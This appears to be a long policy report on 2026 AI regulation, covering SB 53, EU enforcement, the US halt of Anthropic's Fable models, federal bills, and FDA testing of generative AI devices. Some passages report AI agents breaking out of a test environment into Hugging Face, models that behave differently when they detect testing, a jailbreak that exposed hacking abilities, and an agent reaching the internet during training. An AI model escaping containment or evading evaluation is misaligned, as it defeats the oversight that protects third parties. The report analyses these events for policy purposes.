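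The frameworks also gave outsiders little reason to trust the companies' decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

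Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and admit that scoring involved judgement. The grades don't measure safety, since a careful company might write a vague document. It is also harsh to expect a young industry to match aviation, where engineers have learned from decades of accidents. The study appeared before SB 53 took effect, so its scores are most useful as a baseline. Grading the current frameworks in the same way would show whether the law has improved them.

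The EU's AI Office has begun to ask companies for more than they chose to publish. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Makers of the most powerful models received additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. The companies' answers are not public.

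### Whether companies kept their commitments

The best-known dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

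OpenAI replied that a high cyber rating alone did not trigger those safeguards. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. In that report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as if it did, as a precaution. No penalty appears to have followed. If a company writes an unclear rule and then interprets it after a complaint, a court may struggle to find a violation.

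SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague safety frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes a stated test of hacking ability, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both broke their promises, the Attorney General could easily prove it only against the first. The more specific company therefore risks more fines, although customers or investors might reward its clarity. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem.

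Officials also need a way to discover violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits address this problem, but they are too new to have produced evidence. The World Internet Conference found a similar gap in most of the 24 countries it reviewed, which were better prepared in their institutions than in testing, verification and accountability.

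The public evidence does not show how often companies follow their frameworks. To find out, auditors would need access to internal records and would have to examine ordinary decisions as well as the ones that led to complaints.

### Whether the risk fell

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during SB 53's first year, but the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. In Regulatory Oversight's (2025) summary of the law, most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside of testing, in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and nobody was injured.

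This is a serious fault in the law, because an incident that hurts nobody is the kind of warning regulators need. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said the governor should have accepted his original, stricter bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

The EU did no better. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. In July the Commission could not yet enforce its rules, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. That exclusion could leave similar incidents outside the law even now. California's duties on internal use, however, show that legislators can cover such models.

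On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that AI companies should get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The Commission does not appear to have followed this with a recall or a fine on a frontier developer by early December. It may lack the staff to use its powers often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began.

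In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard the law as a critical first step. They explain that it is meant to produce evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. To make the law work, they recommend that California build up independent testing, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They do not estimate whether the law has reduced risk. Two of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports. The study benefits from their expertise, but their new jobs also show that only a small group of people moves between writing, enforcing and obeying these rules.

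Nobody has shown that any of these laws made a catastrophe less likely. The laws did not prevent every serious failure, as the break-ins show, but more might have happened without them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, which may have reduced the risk for a time, but OpenAI did not cite SB 53 as a reason.

From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state will combine the figures and remove companies' names. If a summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none or the definition left them out, as with Hugging Face. A count of all unauthorised escapes from test environments, alongside the number of test runs, would be much more informative, and developers that monitor their agents should already have the records.

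## The US government's control over model releases in 2026

In June 2026, the federal government forced two Anthropic models offline and delayed the full launch of an OpenAI model. Congress had not passed a law specifically to let officials keep models off the market, and state laws on frontier developers do not give officials that power.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

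Under the scheme, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The developer and officials would choose those early partners together. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, partly to give defenders a head start. The order stated that its section on model releases did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

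The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several weaknesses in the review. Developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find a danger. The review would also put sensitive details about models on federal computers, where attackers might look for them. And because it would cover only models that are good at hacking, it would miss other models that could help someone make a biological virus.

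### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both products use the same model, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block the most dangerous requests.

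The department used its export control powers. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the directive covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, though its less powerful models kept running. A clinic whose software depended on Fable 5 would have lost it that evening without notice, even if the FDA had cleared the software.

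Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The administration feared that hostile users could reach the hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one specific instance and did not defeat all of Fable 5's safeguards. It also believed that the same technique would expose similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such restriction. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a flaw this small, nobody could release a new one.

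The ban on foreigners was poorly suited to the stated danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. The government may have chosen export control because it was the quickest legal tool available.

The government began to relax the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the rest on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

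Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and would assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

These are mostly promises about later models, and Bove reports no specific repair to Fable 5. There may have been a repair that neither side described, or officials may have decided after further testing that the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said. If neither happened, the government withdrew a model because of a technical flaw and then restored it in return for cooperation. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the two sides negotiated in private and the department published no finding.

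### Security or retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. The Defense Department wanted terms that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, after the company refused the department's terms, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also stopped defence contractors from using the models in their government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators.

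All of this is documented, but the claim that the June directive was a further punishment is an inference from it. Kahn attributes that claim to some people in the industry and policy experts. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 supports it, because if the same jailbreak worked on a rival's model, the government treated similar products differently.

But two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, even though it had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department, so their worry was not confined to a company they disliked. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, perhaps partly because the companies responded differently. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting that Bove cites.

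An official who sincerely feared the jailbreak might still have acted faster against Anthropic than against a friendlier company. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who co-wrote a proposal to regulate large developers instead of models, said he could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Anthropic had advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and others thought this had provoked the directive. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a government would eventually believe a company that kept describing its product as a weapon.

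### OpenAI's launch and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". No public order or legal finding accompanied the request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

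In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order required, but did not publish it. The White House accord of 29 September was also voluntary. On 3 December, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced in October, set further deadlines. Frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer.

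### Licensing without a law

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States had begun to license frontier models without passing a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government decided which standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when it could be released to the public. After what happened to Anthropic, a company could hardly treat a request from the same officials as optional.

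Read literally, the executive order does not conflict with the directive of 12 June, though the Center for American Progress calls the directive a stark contradiction of it. The order says only that its section on releases does not authorise licensing, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce used one of those powers to issue the directive. But a developer that read the order on 2 June would have had no reason to expect the directive ten days later.

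Ball made a similar argument from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the order was in practice an involuntary approval system. He complained that nobody knew how to get approved, and that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

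The comparison with licensing is fair in practice, although no published rule in June forbade a company to release a frontier model without approval, and OpenAI did not test what would happen if it refused. In one respect, companies were worse off than under a licence. A drug company can read the FDA's requirements, submit evidence and challenge a refusal, whereas Anthropic got a letter that took effect at once and gave no specifics.

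Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a president gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election but withholds it from the other party. In the other, he holds up a model that competes with one from a company his family has invested in. The Center gives no evidence that either has happened. Published criteria would not prevent all such abuse, but a rejected company could cite the criteria in court.

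Five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions in a letter on 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which laws allow such restrictions, who makes the decisions, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, the issue on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

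The senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable overnight. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but other news can also move a single company's shares. They also cited Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because an American model's refusals hindered its work. Such refusals are a real problem for defenders, but they came from the model's safeguards, and the senators only suggest that government pressure makes developers set safeguards too strictly. Their general worry is still reasonable, because a hospital that relies on a model for patient care would want a backup that an American official cannot switch off.

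### The case for acting quickly

Several critics accept that the government may have had good reason to act. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The senators accept that there may be real security concerns. Kapoor and Narayanan, who generally oppose restrictions on models, concede that a short delay can give defenders time to fix weak systems. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

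A jailbreak is also hard to discuss in a public hearing, because a detailed public notice would teach it to more people. It can spread in minutes, so if officials wait until they are certain, attackers may use it first.

Suppose that suspending a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that attackers could do $200 million of damage a day if its safeguards had failed completely. Suspension is then worthwhile if officials think the chance of complete failure is above 10%, as they might well think on the first evening. If three days of testing lowered the chance to 2%, the expected damage would fall to $4 million a day. Each further day of suspension would then cause a net loss of $16 million, or $240 million over fifteen days. The real numbers are unknown, but the same reasoning would apply to them. Officials can justify a halt of a few days when they know little about the risk, but they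 need better evidence to continue it.

The need for secrecy is similarly limited. Officials can keep the technique confidential and still publish what level of danger justifies a halt, which agency decides, and what conditions would end the halt.

The Fable case shows that a government can halt a leading model within hours, at least when one company runs the model on its own servers and obeys the order. Nobody outside the negotiations can check how dangerous the jailbreak was, so it is unclear whether the halt prevented any attack. No court ruled on whether export law allows such an order, because the dispute ended in a negotiated deal.

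### What the bills would change

Congress began work on a law before the Fable dispute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had spent months negotiating a long draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject.

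In November and December lawmakers produced three stronger proposals, while Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own. They compare as follows:

| Proposal | Approval needed before release? | Who tests the models | Power to halt a model | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | No | Private verifiers with a government licence, for the largest developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk, with time limits | Overrides them |
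| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Independent verifiers | Yes, for dangerous models | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verifiers | Yes, for dangerous models | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once | Keeps stronger ones |
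| Anthropic's draft | No | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published procedure for halting a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Penalties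 for defying an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

The Fable restriction lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it, but Commerce would have had to give reasons that a judge could examine. The bill counts help with cyber weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same would have been a legal defence. The bill would also have made its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still have cited some other danger and used export controls again.

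Supporters of the July version wanted one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would block state laws immediately, while its system of private verifiers would take years to build. The group also feared that courts might read the wording broadly enough to cover state laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill preserves state rules on how people use AI, which should protect most medical laws, but it would have left a gap in the supervision of frontier developers.

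The revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three current bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A statute would improve on that practice if it stated the criteria and set deadlines. But if it made developers prove their models safe, it would face the free speech problem that Mark and Scher describe.

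The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three on development. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Officials could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or require a set amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The act's liability rules are also the most ambitious, making developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI. The July FRONTIER Act relied on fines and left general liability law in place.

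The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Republican Celeste Maloy says companies should show they have done the necessary work before releasing a model widely. Jacobs, a Democrat, describes the proposal as a minimum that states could exceed. The proposal's main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it passed in January 2027, regular testing might not begin until mid-2028. Hiring and training government evaluators takes time, but some duties, such as reporting incidents, hardly need that long.

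Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic's draft sets the same figures for a halt, 50 people or $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would have a reason to please the developer.

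Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft may make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic had lost its best model for 18 days, so it had an obvious interest in a high bar for halting releases, although it also knew first-hand what can go wrong without one. Making officials go to court first would protect developers from a repeat of June, but it could delay the response when a jailbreak is spreading. A short halt followed by a prompt hearing, as in the July FRONTIER Act, deals with both problems better. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

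Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. The shutdown requirement would complement the other bills, because an order to halt a model is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

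None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Even then, a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

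## How a regulator could judge an AI system safe enough

No useful AI system is free of risk. An official with the power to approve or halt a system therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then find out whether the system stays within that limit.

### Three standards of acceptable risk

A regulator could set a fixed limit on risk, require the benefits to exceed the harm, or require the system to be no worse than the person or product it replaces. Suppose an app that advises diabetics on insulin makes a serious error in 1 of every 5,000 instructions, while nurses giving the same advice make 1 in 2,000. A regulator with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would reject the app, but one that compared it with nurses would accept it. A regulator weighing benefit against harm would need to know how patients manage without the app. If most of them get no advice between appointments and their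 blood sugar stays dangerously high, the app might be worth having even at a much higher error rate.

A fixed limit on errors is the easiest standard to publish and enforce, but its strictness depends heavily on the unit. Under a limit of one dangerous error per 10,000 instructions, a patient who receives three instructions a day could have about a 10% chance of getting a dangerous one within a year. A limit per patient per year would be clearer. Any fixed limit also doesn't account for what happens to people who have to go without the product.

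Weighing benefit against harm suits medicine because the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit too. It suits frontier models less well. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the patients who died might never have used the model.

Comparing an AI system with a human requires no agreed number, but somebody has to choose which human to use. For medical questions with no single right answer, the FDA has suggested either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the accepted standard of care or a median clinician. A panel probably does better than most of its members would alone, so some products would match the median clinician but not the panel.

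Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has unusually good evidence of this kind. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is so large that it would probably remain if the cars were compared with a somewhat different group of drivers.

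On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because an average over 270 million miles can hide bad behaviour in a rare situation, and a crash at freeway speed is more likely to kill. Waymo's cars also share software, so a mistake such as ignoring a roadblock can recur across the fleet until engineers fix it, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually that driver's alone. A regulator should therefore compare software with people separately in each setting, which is roughly what California did by leaving the city streets open.

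### What a clean test record can prove

If a system fails at an unknown rate p, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

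An AI system that completes 100 trials without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 3%. To show that an insulin app makes fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 instructions, its maker would need to test about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If one error occurs, the maker would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no other errors.

A good product can easily fail such a test. An app that errs once in 50,000 instructions has one-fifth of the maximum allowed error rate, but it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 cases. A regulator could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to a longer test that allows a few errors. With 77,500 cases and up to three errors allowed, that app would pass about 93% of the time, while an app exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time.

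The same arithmetic applies to Waymo. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 270 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries, but it is too short to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

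Somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right. At five minutes a case, a doctor would need 2,500 hours to grade 30,000 cases. A language model could grade them much faster, but if it missed half of the serious errors, finding none would only show that their true rate was below 1 in 5,000.

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the test cases leave out people with kidney disease, who clear insulin slowly. If they make up 2% of users and the app gives them dangerous advice 5% of the time, these errors alone bring the overall error rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The trials also have to be independent. If testers reword 300 medical cases 100 times each, they have 30,000 trials, but an error that depends on the medicine rather than the wording will show up in all the versions of a case or in none. The test then provides little more evidence than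 300 trials would, so an error rate of 1% remains plausible.

An update causes a different problem, because the clean record comes from tests of the old version. The maker can run the same cases again if grading is cheap. Running more cases does not help if the model can tell when it is being tested, as recent frontier models often can, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Testing cannot set an upper limit on the risk that AI causes human extinction. If each year counted as one trial, showing that the annual risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years of survival, with AI unchanged throughout. Survival so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was.

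A fixed limit on extinction risk would be hard to apply even if everyone accepted it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, suggests that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which exceeds the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which falls within it. The British limit was meant for industrial accidents, so a limit for extinction should presumably be much stricter, but a regulator would still have no way to test which group was right.

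### How the FDA might test generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 is the most detailed official attempt to apply these ideas to medical products that use generative AI. The agency is seeking a new method because such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is considering a process modelled on how medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams, practise under supervision and then face periodic checks rather than being tested on every possible patient.

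The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

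The FDA's examples show how the axes combine. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though it is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake in the stroke treatment is far more dangerous.

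Makers could not lower their software's position with careful wording. Hall Render explains that advice can direct an action without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation may begin with general facts and end with an instruction, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop. It may also place software for patients higher on the harm axis, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

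A chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms need urgent care belongs in the second position on the activity axis, because the user carries out the action. It belongs near the top of the harm axis because, although most users may have colds, a few will have heart attacks. An insulin adviser such as UpDoc's belongs in almost the same place, since the patient injects the dose and too much insulin can kill. If the software controlled an insulin pump directly, it would move to one of the two positions for systems that take action themselves.

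Yet these two products need very different tests. The insulin adviser does one job, within a maximum dose that a clinician has set, while the chatbot may be asked about any symptom. The grid would be more useful if it also accounted for the range of questions a product has to handle. Covington also points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect at each position, or how the positions relate to the three existing device classes.

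After placing a device on the grid, its maker would run benchmark tests, which involve no patients. The FDA proposes ten elements and would select those that suit the device's use and risk. The failures in this table are illustrations:

| Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Reassures a patient with chest pain, or sends everyone with a cold to hospital |
| Staying within scope | Gives advice it should refuse after a user keeps insisting, or refuses ordinary questions |
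| Knowing its limits | States outdated guidance with confidence |
| Clinical knowledge | Misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs |
| Gathering information | Settles on a diagnosis before asking an obvious question |
| Calculation | Confuses two units for blood sugar |
| Communication | Uses words the patient can't follow, or encourages too much trust |
| Consistency | Changes its advice when a patient rewords the same question |
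| Performance across groups | Mishears people with one accent more often than others |
| Acting as an agent | Sends off a prescription before a required human check |

Testers would examine the finished product as well as the underlying model. The maker would set the passing scores in advance, and any grader, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the underlying model's developer. The FDA is also considering letting outside organisations run the tests or keep the test cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Keeping the cases private would help, because a model's training data may include public tests.

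Benchmarks do not show how people will use a device, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. Its five approaches, from least to most demanding, are these:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the software answers questions from real patients' past records.
2. Shadow deployment: it runs during live care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors play patients and talk to it.
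4. Clinician adjudication: doctors judge what it did in real cases.
5. A prospective study: researchers follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Many products could reasonably skip the fifth approach. But the first two would miss the main problem that the Oxford trial found with chatbots, which was that members of the public left out important facts or misunderstood good advice, because nobody acts on the output in either approach. Trained actors may also describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do. A symptom chatbot should therefore be tested with untrained users before its maker sells it. Tests of the insulin adviser's arithmetic could rely more on past records, but it would also need a test of whether it correctly recognises what patients say.

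Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, calls the testing methods reasonable but expects makers to struggle to work out how many cases they need and how to analyse them. She also objects that the FDA has not explained how makers should decide what counts as acceptable performance, which they arguably need to do before choosing a test.

### Trading tests before sale for monitoring afterwards

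The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the software is updated and its users change. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about updates is correct.

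Accepting less evidence before sale makes much more sense if the maker releases the product gradually. Suppose 10,000 patients each receive three instructions a day from an insulin app, and doctors review a random 1% of them, or 300 a day. If the app makes a serious error once in 1,000 instructions, the doctors will find one about every three days. By then, patients will have received about 100. Suppose instead that the maker starts with 100 patients and doctors review every instruction. The doctors do the same amount of work and find errors just as fast, but patients receive only about one serious error for each one the doctors find. The smaller group would include fewer unusual patients, so the maker should expand in stages.

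Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to accept it. The FDA may also need new legal powers to require the monitoring, and it deliberately left questions of legal authority out of its paper. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency might end up relying heavily on the companies for updates.

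The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice by the October deadline, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design products with the categories in mind instead of the risks. It also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it, since a tool that prepares someone for an appointment differs from one that changes a dose today.

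The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks because the word "competency" suggests that a device has general, human-like skill. This is a good criticism, since a doctor who passes an exam on heart disease probably also knows when to call an ambulance, but a model's success on one task is weaker evidence about its skill at another. The Chamber's request that industry help write the standards is more worrying, although the FDA could use companies' knowledge without letting them set the passing scores.

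Few organisations want to do the monitoring. Healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, Vaidya reports. In an earlier consultation, hospitals also said that monitoring was the manufacturers' job, while a device makers' lobby said that software that does not change by itself might not need monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. The hospitals' association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, according to 24x7, a medical equipment magazine. The maker should probably pay for and run the analysis, but only the clinic knows what happened to the patient, so the FDA would need to require both to share records.

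### Safety cases for frontier models

A medical regulator can at least count the errors a product makes in doing its job. A frontier model's worst outcomes are too rare or too dangerous to test directly, so its developer has to argue from what it can measure. The developer can set out that argument in a safety case, stating a claim, explaining why it should be true, giving evidence for each step, and answering the strongest objections. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

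OpenAI's training run of September 2026, in which an agent reached the internet, can serve as a short example. The argument below has the same two parts as OpenAI's, but the evidence and the rebuttal are illustrations:

1. Claim: the training run will not harm anyone outside the company.
2. Argument: the agent cannot reach the live internet, and if it did, monitoring would alert staff in time to stop it.
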